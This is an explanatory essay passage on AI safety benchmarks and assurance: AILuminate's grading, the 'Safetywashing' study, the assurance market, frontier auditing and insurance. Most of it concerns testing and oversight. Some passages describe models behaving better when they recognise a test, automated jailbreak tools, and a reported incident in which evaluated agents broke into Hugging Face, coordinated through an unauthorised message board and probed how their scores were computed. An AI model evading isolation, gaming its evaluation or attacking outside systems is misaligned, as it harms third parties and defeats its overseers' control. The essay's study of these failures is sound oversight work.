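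There is some evidence that standards favour what is easy to check. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Wrong doses and missing logs suit such tests well. A repeatable test for whether a model would deceive its operators is much harder to write, especially if the model can recognise that it is being tested. The first standard to be finished was also about management, which auditors have long experience checking. This is partly because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, but it means that companies can already show official compliance in their paperwork while standards for their systems' accuracy and robustness are still to come.

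Defenders of the system can reply that frontier testing is too unsettled to standardise. Evaluators still disagree about methods, and tests of dangerous knowledge can go out of date quickly. A harmonised standard takes years to write and legally protects anyone who follows it, so a developer could keep that protection while using a weak test. The British government gave a similar reason for not yet certifying assurance processes. The EU can revise a code of practice faster than a standard.

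The reply is convincing about detailed test methods, but it doesn't justify leaving frontier developers to check themselves. Soder and Oueslati proposed requiring a qualified outsider to choose and run the tests, under an accreditation scheme for evaluators that the AI Office would oversee. Their proposal didn't depend on a settled method. Britain and Singapore have taken roughly this approach for ordinary products, accrediting testers before anyone has standardised the tests.

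## A chatbot hazard benchmark and what such tests say about frontier risk

While Europe's standards committee was still drafting its standards, the industry consortium MLCommons built a test that grades chatbots from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons is a non-profit with academics and large and small companies on its board. It grew out of a group that made benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) to measure the speed of AI systems.

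On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, MLCommons announced a working group on "AI Safety". *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC* (Kanter, 2023) listed toxicity, misinformation and bias among the safety risks of language models. Companies and academics were therefore using "AI safety" for the everyday faults of chatbots before Britain or the United States had a safety institute.

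### From "AI Safety" to "Risk and Reliability"

The group published a trial version, the AI Safety Benchmark 0.5, in April 2024. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote that unsafe AI could cause harms ranging from persuasive scams to "existential threats like biowarfare and rogue AI agents". Their test covered only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and had 43,090 prompts for seven of 13 planned hazard categories. They warned people not to use it to judge whether a system was safe, and did not name the models they had tested. They hoped that the next version would be useful to regulators and standards bodies, including the British, American and Japanese safety institutes and Singapore's IMDA.

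Version 1.0 followed in December 2024 under the name AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe it in detail in *AILuminate*, where they call it an "AI Risk and Reliability" benchmark. The working group had taken the same name by then. They give no reason for the new wording and still call it an "AI-safety benchmark" in the body of the paper. One likely reason is caution, since they ask readers to treat the results strictly as measurements of risk and reliability and add that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

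The new name is not much more accurate. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of an event's probability and severity, but say their hazard categories were "not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The group's aims also hardly changed. Its old MLCommons web page, *AI Safety Working Group*, and its new one, *AI Risk & Reliability*, both promise safety benchmarks to guide developers, purchasers and policymakers. MLCommons removed "safety" from the group's name, as governments did with their institutes, but kept testing for the same kinds of harm.

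AI developers and academics had more influence over the benchmark than testing companies did. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford University and TU Eindhoven, and staff from Meta, NVIDIA, Intel and Microsoft contributed to the trial version. Credo AI, which sells risk-management software, also contributed to that version, and the testing company PRISM Eval contributed to the next. SaferAI, a group concerned with frontier risk, contributed to both. The 2025 paper lists a member of the European Commission's AI Office as an author, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation was a partner in the work.

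### What AILuminate tests

The benchmark has 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

- physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property;
- contextual: sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections.

Each test consists of one message and one reply. The reply counts as a violation if it breaks the written rules for any category. Under the weapons rule, for example, a chatbot may explain what nerve gas is but may not help anyone make it. It may also repeat common knowledge that is too general to act on, and characters in a story may say things the chatbot itself may not.

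Under the rule for specialised advice, graders look for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true, so they aren't checking that the product works. The hospital's chatbot would pass if it recommended ten times the right dose and added that the patient should ask a doctor, but fail if it gave the right dose without that warning. MLCommons concedes in its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, that a chatbot that refuses every request would also pass, although it thinks such systems are rare. Singapore's testers guard against this by also checking harmless requests.

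Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts, which MLCommons divided into two sets of 12,000, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can use the practice set to find faults. MLCommons keeps the official set secret, because a developer who knew the prompts could train a model to handle them without making it safer in general. The prompts imitate users who are not expert attackers. Half ask directly for something harmful, and the other half use a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

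Reading 12,000 replies for every product would take people too long, so several language models judge them together. MLCommons trained some of these models further for the job. It doesn't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, since a developer could otherwise install the same judges as a filter and get a perfect grade. The judges are set to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless replies. People check a small sample. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judges' mistakes the largest source of error they have observed, and warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

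### One grade, worked through

The grade starts from the share of replies that break the rules. MLCommons then compares this share with that of a reference system:

violation rate = violating replies ÷ all replies

ratio = the product's violation rate ÷ the reference system's violation rate

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best performers among fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using the worse of their two results. Suppose these models give 150 and 192 violating replies to the 12,000 official prompts. The reference is then 192, or 1.6%, and the grades are as follows.

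| Grade | Rule | Violating replies out of 12,000 in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of replies | 0–12 |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | 13–96 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 97–287 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 288–575 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 576 or more |

A chatbot with 240 violating replies has a rate of 2% and a ratio of 1.25, which earns it a "Good". If small open models improve and the reference falls to 120 violating replies, the ratio rises to 2 and the same chatbot becomes "Fair" without having changed. The moving reference encourages developers to keep improving, but it also prevents buyers from reading the grade as a fixed level of safety. MLCommons makes the grade harder to interpret by describing "Good" as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and the "minimum acceptable" level in the next.

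The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 130 of the 240 violations are answers about weapons, and the other 11 hazards have ten each. The chatbot has helped with or encouraged 13% of the weapons requests. If the reference system did so for 2%, the chatbot's ratio for weapons is 6.5 and its weapons grade is "Poor", but its overall grade is still "Good". MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer could discover the weakness.

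### Who uses the grades

The first English results covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. MLCommons chose the developers of most public interest and let the project's sponsors add their own models. Developers could also opt out, so a missing grade may reflect a company's choice. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA as having done so.

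The overall grade is meant to help people without technical training decide, for example, whether to buy a system. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let companies advertise the grade if they name the product, the language, the test version and the date they looked up the result. Companies may not publicise practice results, compare their grade with scores on other benchmarks, or suggest that MLCommons endorses the product. But they may quote the overall grade alone, so the maker of the chatbot in the example could truthfully advertise a "Good" without mentioning weapons.

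These rules show how MLCommons wants buyers to use the grades, not whether many do. Testing companies use the benchmark's name, though not always carefully. LatticeFlow AI's catalogue entry, *MLCommons / AILuminate*, includes "Bias & Fairness" in the benchmark's coverage, although AILuminate doesn't test for bias. A working group was still developing a method for that, starting with gender stereotypes.

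In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) moved into assurance by announcing the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program is meant to fill the gap between standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and how systems actually perform, and MLCommons presents reliability as the main thing companies need to verify before adopting AI. Such a program could give the hospital some of the evidence about a chatbot's behaviour that a management certificate lacks. But Google and Microsoft are backing a program built on a benchmark that also grades their own models. MLCommons responds to such concerns by saying that it defines its tests through an open process and that several outside companies write the prompts.

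MLCommons is also helping to write international standards for testing AI. In describing that work, it calls AILuminate a benchmark for "security and product safety" and compares it to crash ratings for cars. The comparison suits accidents better than attacks, because attackers search for a system's weakest point.

The safety test was still in its first major version at the latest count. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists editions in English, French and Chinese, and 109 models benchmarked. MLCommons has added a draft Jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which covers the same hazards but disguises the requests. None of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the same drop and adds that several frontier models had earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal conditions.

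### The "safetywashing" study of 2024

Three months after the trial version came out, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's capability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that helped Scale build Humanity's Last Exam. They were worried about safetywashing, in which a developer presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer could do this without lying if the "safety" score rises whenever a model becomes more capable.

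They first needed a single measure of capability, so they collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

They then looked for the set of weights that, when used to add up each model's 12 scores, spreads the models as far apart as possible. Statisticians call this set of weights the first principal component. If B is the table and PC₁ the weights, then:

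capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest models in the sample, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. If four models rank A, B, C, D on capability and A, B, D, C on safety, it is 0.8. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low.

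In this table of selected results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; researchers use it to study how to supervise stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
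| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the benchmarks it studied were closely tied to capability. It also found that Google DeepMind had misused one of them, a test of social bias called BBQ. BBQ includes some questions whose answers are stated in the text, to contrast with the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Google DeepMind had reported scores on these easier questions as a measure of safety, although they had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

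A high correlation makes a better score weak evidence of safety work, because the developer might have achieved it by training a larger model. The property being measured can still be important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also produce one. The sample was small, and several of its models came from the same families, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the large gap between TruthfulQA and the jailbreak tests.

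Ren and colleagues didn't examine MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, but its results suggest that it doesn't mainly track capability. The English edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Gemma 2 9b, a small open model, the same "Very Good" grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most capable models of its day. This is a single comparison, not a correlation, but it makes sense because how often a model refuses harmful requests depends heavily on how its developer trained it to respond to them. AILuminate therefore seems less open than a test like TruthfulQA to the particular abuse that Ren and colleagues described.

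In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 released a method for auditing benchmarks one question at a time to find out which abilities each question measures (Ai2's *BenchMIRT*). This could show that a benchmark mixes safety questions with questions that are merely difficult, which a single correlation for the whole test would hide.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. The list began with problems that the MLCommons group had found in the trial version of its own benchmark and feared would create "a false sense of safety". The group used an early form of the list to check AILuminate. One risk on the list was that the prompts might not reflect the variety of real use. The group had adopted none of the three remedies listed for it, such as collecting prompts from deployed systems. Its reason was that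 people who ask a chatbot about suicide or abuse have not agreed to let a consortium use their messages.

Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. These trade-offs complicate the use of a single safety score.

### Why buyers may not care

The hospital can reasonably answer the charge of safetywashing by saying that a test whose scores improve with capability can still help its purchasing department choose between two products. If a newer model gives three wrong doses in 300 answers instead of six, patients are better off whether the developer worked on safety or just trained a larger model.

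Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores correlate with capability, that property will probably improve as models do. They advise researchers to work on the problems that larger models won't solve. A dosage test can therefore be useful to a hospital even if it is a poor measure of progress in safety research.

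The same score is misleading when a developer uses it to tell the public that its models are becoming safer overall. As models in the study became more capable, they repeated fewer misconceptions but also contained more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Buyers have reason to value the first change, but that doesn't address the risk from the second.

### What a good grade says about dangerous capabilities

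How much a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen depends on what the model knows and whether that person can get it to answer. AILuminate tests only the second, and only for an unskilled user who sends one message. If a developer replaced its model with one that knew far more biology and refused just as often, the grade would stay the same, but each answer that got through would be more dangerous. The study's correlations for WMDP, which ran from −0.81 for chemistry to −0.88 for biology, suggest that models usually gained hazardous knowledge as they improved, unless developers took steps to remove it.

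A bad grade can also mislead, by overstating the risk. An old model that encourages a user to make nerve gas but gets the chemistry wrong has broken the rules without giving much help. In a pilot test that combined pictures with text, Ghosh and colleagues found open models that were "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable successor would understand it and might comply.

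Skilled attackers widen the gap further. PRISM Eval built a tool that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies, and in early trials it raised the success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. By August 2026 the best defences were much stronger, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that, for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, breaking the strongest of four leading models cost more than a hundred times as much as breaking the weakest. Someone who downloads an open model can instead retrain it to stop refusing. MLCommons treats any model changed in this way as a different system, to which the published grade no longer applies.

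The test does not cover other frontier risks, such as an AI agent that escapes supervision or deceives its operators; none of its 12 hazards involves either. Openly harmful prompts would also reveal little about how a chatbot handles the kind of question in Scale's DualChem, which a student and a weapon-maker might both ask.

A "Poor" grade for weapons is still a useful warning, since it means that even a clumsy request may work. MLCommons says that its tests have "only negative predictive power", meaning that a good result shows only that the testers found no critical weakness. Even a chatbot that refused all 1,000 weapons prompts could have a true failure rate of about 0.3% on prompts of the same kind. If it received 100,000 such requests, it might answer 300. A company could reasonably accept that rate for insults or bad legal advice, but even one answer could be too many if it gave the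 wrong person working instructions to make a pathogen.

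## Frontier risk groups turn to auditing, insurance and the assurance market

A good benchmark grade cannot rule out that a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen, so people who worry about such catastrophes need other evidence. Since 2024 many of them have looked to auditors, insurers and investors for it, and have adopted the language of those businesses. Groups concerned with frontier risk, as well as testing companies, have therefore brought commercial vocabulary into AI safety.

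### A $276 billion forecast

In 2024 Juniper Ventures, an investment firm in San Francisco, forecast that the market for "AI assurance technology" would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Juniper invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a Norwegian certification company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. Juniper therefore stood to gain if other investors believed its forecast.

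Juniper also has ties to people who work on frontier risk. Many of them write on the online forum LessWrong, where a guide called *AI safety and entrepreneurship* lists the firm as a sympathetic investor. The guide quotes Juniper's aim of backing companies that make AI "safe, secure and beneficial for humanity".

Juniper's category was very broad. The Social Market Foundation used the definition in its 2024 briefing on British assurance and listed examples in five areas. The division into columns here is an interpretation.

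| Area | Closer to frontier risk | Closer to ordinary business needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Keeping AI systems from seeking power | Preventing failures when automated trading systems interact |
| Security | Devices that detect the use of stolen chips to train a model | Firewalls that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs |
| Auditing | Tools for interpreting a model's internal workings | Checks for bias and data protection |
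| Risk management | Controlled access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Software for reporting to regulators |
| Authentication | Identification for AI agents | Watermarks and content moderation |

A single total for all this doesn't measure how much anyone would spend on alignment, because compliance software and firewalls could account for nearly all of it.

The Social Market Foundation attributes the figure to Juniper's "modelling" without explaining the model. The two end points imply that the market would more than double every year for seven years:

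annual growth = (276 ÷ 1.6)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 109%

At that rate, sales would reach about $30 billion in 2027. Gartner (2026), a research company, expects businesses to spend almost $4.8 billion that year on securing AI, which is only one of Juniper's five areas. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* puts sales of off-the-shelf AI governance software at $15.8 billion in 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software. That implies a total of roughly $226 billion for all AI software, less than Juniper expected for assurance alone. Juniper also counted hardware and services, so the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but Juniper's figure is hard to believe.

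Policy researchers repeated the forecast anyway. In the Social Market Foundation's briefing, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies advanced AI, calculated that Britain could earn almost $24 billion a year by 2030 if it won the same share of this market as it had of cyber security. In March 2025 Soder and Oueslati told EU policymakers that the assurance market was "already estimated" to reach $276 billion, without naming the investor behind the estimate. BABL AI, an auditing firm, advertised its mention in the forecast report. *BABL AI Featured in the 2024 AI Assurance Technology Market Report* (Werner, 2024) credits the report to a different organisation, the International Panel on the Information Environment.

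Both pairs of researchers used the commercial case to argue for stricter rules on frontier AI. The Social Market Foundation's briefing proposed a three-year path to mandatory standards, limited to significant risks. The standards could require developers to evaluate their models, attack them in tests and protect the weights from theft. They would create customers for assurance, which companies would have to buy to comply, much as emissions standards had created customers for climate technology. The briefing also asked for £50 million in prizes and similar rewards, because few firms would pay for basic research before they had customers.

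Soder and Oueslati made a related case to European businesses. They argued that a car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up has to accept a large AI developer's model on the developer's terms. Mandatory outside assessment would give the start-up independent information about the model. They wanted tests of systemic risk, but presented them partly as help for companies that build ordinary products.

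### Why safety researchers wanted customers

One reason was money. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* contrasts $250 million for AI safety with more than $67 billion a year invested in AI development, and argues that the safety field makes too little use of commercial markets. A contributor to *AI safety needs startups* adds that companies can get their tools into sensitive industries more easily than non-profits can, but says AI safety companies have "a very bad track record" of keeping to their principles.

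*Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, which describes a joint project between the research group Apart Research and people from Juniper, tries to deal with that problem in advance. It favours start-ups whose profits depend entirely on making AI safer, whose founders have deep technical knowledge, and which do not compete with the leading AI developers. The first condition is hard to meet, because a company that sells a monitoring tool earns money when customers buy it, whether or not it catches anything.

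Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, has gone furthest in this direction. On 20 January 2026 it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its evaluations was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet. It expected frontier AI safety to be "a large market" and intended to "build out and shape" it. The company started with tools for monitoring AI agents that write code, and plans to adapt them for a wider range of customers.

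Juniper, which had forecast an enormous assurance market, was one of the investors and so came to own part of Apollo, a leading evaluator of frontier models. DNV's announcement lists Apollo among Juniper's assurance investments, alongside a company that builds private AI environments for organisations with sensitive data. The "assurance" label therefore covers both testing whether models deceive their developers and protecting business information.

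### Checking a developer's claims

Frontier developers already invite outsiders to assess some models. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of large developers, describes three jobs for these assessors. Confirmation means checking whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions. Robustness checking means examining the same safety claim by a different method. Supplementation means helping the developer design or run tests, which adds expertise but doesn't check the developer's work.

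Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a pathogen. The developer decided in advance that a score of 60% on a test of 200 questions about laboratory work would be dangerous. The model got 116 right, or 58%.

To check the claim, assessors might first rerun the questions. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the model could easily be over the limit. The Forum's report notes that assessors tend to repeat tests with results this close to a threshold. They would also ask whether the questions cover the steps at which novices usually fail, or only general microbiology. Finally, they would examine the reasoning from the score to the decision to release the model, where a common mistake is to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

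Assessors who check robustness use their own tests instead of the developer's questions. Biologists could write new tasks, and a red team could try to bypass the safeguards through a long conversation or unusual chemical notation. Apollo would look for signs of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. The developer's claim is more credible if several methods support it.

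| | Test of the hospital's chatbot | Confirmation | Robustness checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does it give a wrong dose? | Does the developer's evidence support its claim? | Does the claim hold up under other methods? |
| Access needed | The finished chatbot and a list of correct doses | The developer's test questions, scoring rules, results and reasoning; a nearly identical model for repeat tests | A representative model, and perhaps one with little safety training |
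| Main security worry | Patients' records | Trade secrets and details of safeguards | Misuse of a model with weaker safeguards |

Unlike the hospital's tester, a frontier assessor often can't do a good job without knowing how the model was trained, partly because capable models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* contains an argument that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

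Assessors also need time. Some have had no access before a model's release, others have had less than a week, and a few have had more than 20 working days. With only a few days, a team can run tests it has already prepared, but may not be able to design new ones or investigate an odd result.

The Forum's members decide who gets this access. According to its report, they would share "only the minimum information necessary" and see outside assessment as a complement to their own work in "appropriate contexts". The report also allows company staff to carry out some of these independent assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. Such a review can be useful, but it isn't third-party assessment in the usual sense.

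### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants outsiders to have much more access. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank. It was founded on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its goal is to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

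*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AVERI's main proposal. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, its protection against theft and how its managers make safety decisions. A model can cause harm before any customer has used it, so testing only released products would miss part of the risk.

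The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly report on a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more private information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can examine risks across the company.
- AAL-3 would leave fewer of the company's assumptions unchecked, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
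- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. It also isn't feasible yet.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The levels rank how much trust an audit deserves, not how safe a model is, so a damning report at AAL-2 would deserve more trust than a reassuring one at AAL-1.

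If a company advertised that it had "achieved AAL-2", a buyer could easily mistake this for a safety grade. The paper proposes a standard report format that gives the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning alongside its level. It also proposes that findings expire when the conditions behind them change, because a model update can make an audit misleading within days. An ISO management certificate, by contrast, can stay valid through many model changes.

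The auditors' list of risks includes severe misuse and theft of models, but also addiction to AI, encouragement of self-harm and errors caused by unreliable performance. The paper's examples of harmful failures include false medical information and faulty computer code. Brundage and colleagues also hope that audits will show that AI works "safely and as advertised", which is very close to the British government's 2021 description of assurance. Here, people concerned with frontier risk have clearly adopted the broader agenda, though they apply it only to developers within about a year of the most advanced systems.

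The paper's many co-authors include both staff from METR, Apollo and SaferAI, which work on severe risks, and staff from UL Solutions, which tests and certifies ordinary products. According to the paper, not all of them necessarily endorse every proposal.

### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

Other proposals would give private assessors a formal legal role. A government would license "independent verification organisations" and decide which outcomes it wants, such as a very low chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen. Each organisation would choose its own tests and certify the developers or models that pass. The certificate would help a developer defend itself if someone later sued it over an injury.

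Certification under this plan would be voluntary, so legal protection gives developers a reason to seek it. Competing verifiers might attract customers with easy tests, and the threat of losing their licences is meant to prevent that. Unlike the committee that drafts the EU's harmonised standards, private verifiers could change their tests as soon as a new attack appeared.

The plan works better for common harms than for rare ones. Officials could revoke a verifier's licence after several chatbots it had certified gave patients dangerous advice, but they would need to discover that a verifier's biological tests were poor before a pandemic occurred. For catastrophic risks they would have to judge the tests directly, which requires the expertise that the plan is meant to draw from the private sector.

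California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have made a version of the idea law. An early draft allowed the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications for three years at a time. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. This protection was controversial because an injured person could find it harder to win compensation if a weak test had missed the fault. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025.

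AVERI's paper, by Brundage and colleagues, instead proposes "safe harbors" for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. These would reduce an auditor's risk of being sued for probing a model, but would not excuse a developer whose model causes harm.

### Insurance as a reason to test

Insurers could create demand for audits without a new law. An insurer that covers damage caused by an AI system has to estimate how likely that damage is, and can charge less or offer more cover when tests go well. The Decoder reported that AVERI hoped pressure from insurers and business customers would push developers towards audits. To strengthen that pressure, Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want governments to buy only from frontier companies whose insurance explicitly covers such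 risks.

The AI Underwriting Company, which has two co-authors on AVERI's paper, combines insurance with its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard is for AI agents that businesses use, such as one that answers customers and issues refunds. Testers try to make the agent produce harmful or invented answers, leak data or misuse the tools it controls. The requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. "Safety" is only one of the six, so AIUC-1 uses the word more narrowly than Japan's institute does. The "society" requirements address AI-assisted cyberattacks and other catastrophic misuse, so a product standard now covers part of the frontier agenda.

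Insurance gives companies a much stronger reason to prevent everyday failures than catastrophes. If an agent wrongly refunds £200 to one customer in a thousand, an insurer can estimate the annual cost from past claims. Nobody has claims data for an engineered pandemic, and the damage could exceed everything the insurer owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, it has little financial reason to consider how much worse the disaster could be. A low premium is therefore weak evidence about frontier risk.

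### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from the non-profit evaluator METR, and one from Redwood Research under contract to METR, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Hundreds of agents joined in, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from each other. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answers.

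The investigators could study the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. A LessWrong commenter, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes a passage in which one agent recognises the activity as malicious and refuses to take part. An outsider who saw only the damage to Hugging Face could not have discovered that.

An ordinary product test would probably have missed the problem. Apollo Research argues that even a frontier test of the final model could not have caught it, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants AI companies to have "embedded evaluators" with the same access as employees. Apollo would probably gain work from such a rule, but METR's experience supports its point about access.

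METR's access still had limits. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. But the LessWrong commenter objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that legislators impose them if companies do not agree.

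METR itself has called for deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. In six days, METR found out a good deal about what the agents did, but it accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

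### Too few buyers, and who pays

Demand for outside checks is much weaker than Juniper's forecast suggests. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* summarises a report that names commercial incentives, regulation and liability as the three forces that should make companies seek outside evaluation. None of them works well enough yet, partly because many organisations outside finance and healthcare know little about the risks. Armilla sells insurance against AI liability, so it benefits when companies take those risks more seriously, but its customers are the sort of businesses the report describes.

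Frontier assessors have few potential clients, and those clients also control what assessors can examine. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers share more, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether anyone publishes the result. Assessors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum's report notes that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity.

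Apollo's published plan assumed that regulations would require independent audits and would require developers to act on worrying results. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that no such regulations exist, so evaluations cannot do what Apollo hoped. That claim is too strong for Europe, where the code of practice for the most capable models now calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. But the essay is right that under voluntary testing, a developer can receive a worrying report and release the model anyway.

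An assessor that depends on a developer's fees may also soften its findings to get the next contract. Ownership, such as Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI, can have the same effect. The risk is greater in frontier testing because there are so few developers that an assessor would struggle to replace the income from a lost client.

Apollo now has this conflict in a new form. It evaluates models for frontier developers and also wants frontier companies to buy its monitoring tools. To protect its mission, it has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo is the first to hold this seat. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve a second one. These directors can object to decisions, but the rest of the board can outvote them.

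There is some evidence that Apollo Research will still disappoint a developer. In February 2026, sixteen days after announcing its change of status, it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas an assessor that cared only about pleasing its clients would have written something reassuring.

AVERI's funding may also create a conflict of interest. Some of the $7.5 million it has raised came from employees of AI companies, who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried". He believes they want more accountability, and they may, but those who own shares in their employers would lose money if an audit went badly. The conflict is less direct than it would be for a firm that signed the audit reports, because AVERI is a think tank that works on how to audit.

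Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and people to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they examine. One option is the clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, which would fund evaluators itself.

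The paper's strongest safeguard is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies. It would be a non-profit whose standards needed government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditors in Singapore and Britain already check whether testers are competent. A body accrediting frontier AI auditors would also have to inspect finished audits, including the confidential parts, because a competent auditor can still write a lenient report for an important client.

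## Whether a wider meaning wins allies or weakens frontier risk work

The frontier audits that AVERI proposes would look for false medical information as well as severe misuse, so some people who worry about catastrophe have already accepted a broad agenda. Others fear that a broad agenda will draw money and attention away from frontier risk. The two groups disagree partly about politics and partly about how broad the word "safety" can be and still be useful. Researchers have tested only small parts of the dispute.

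### The case for a broad alliance

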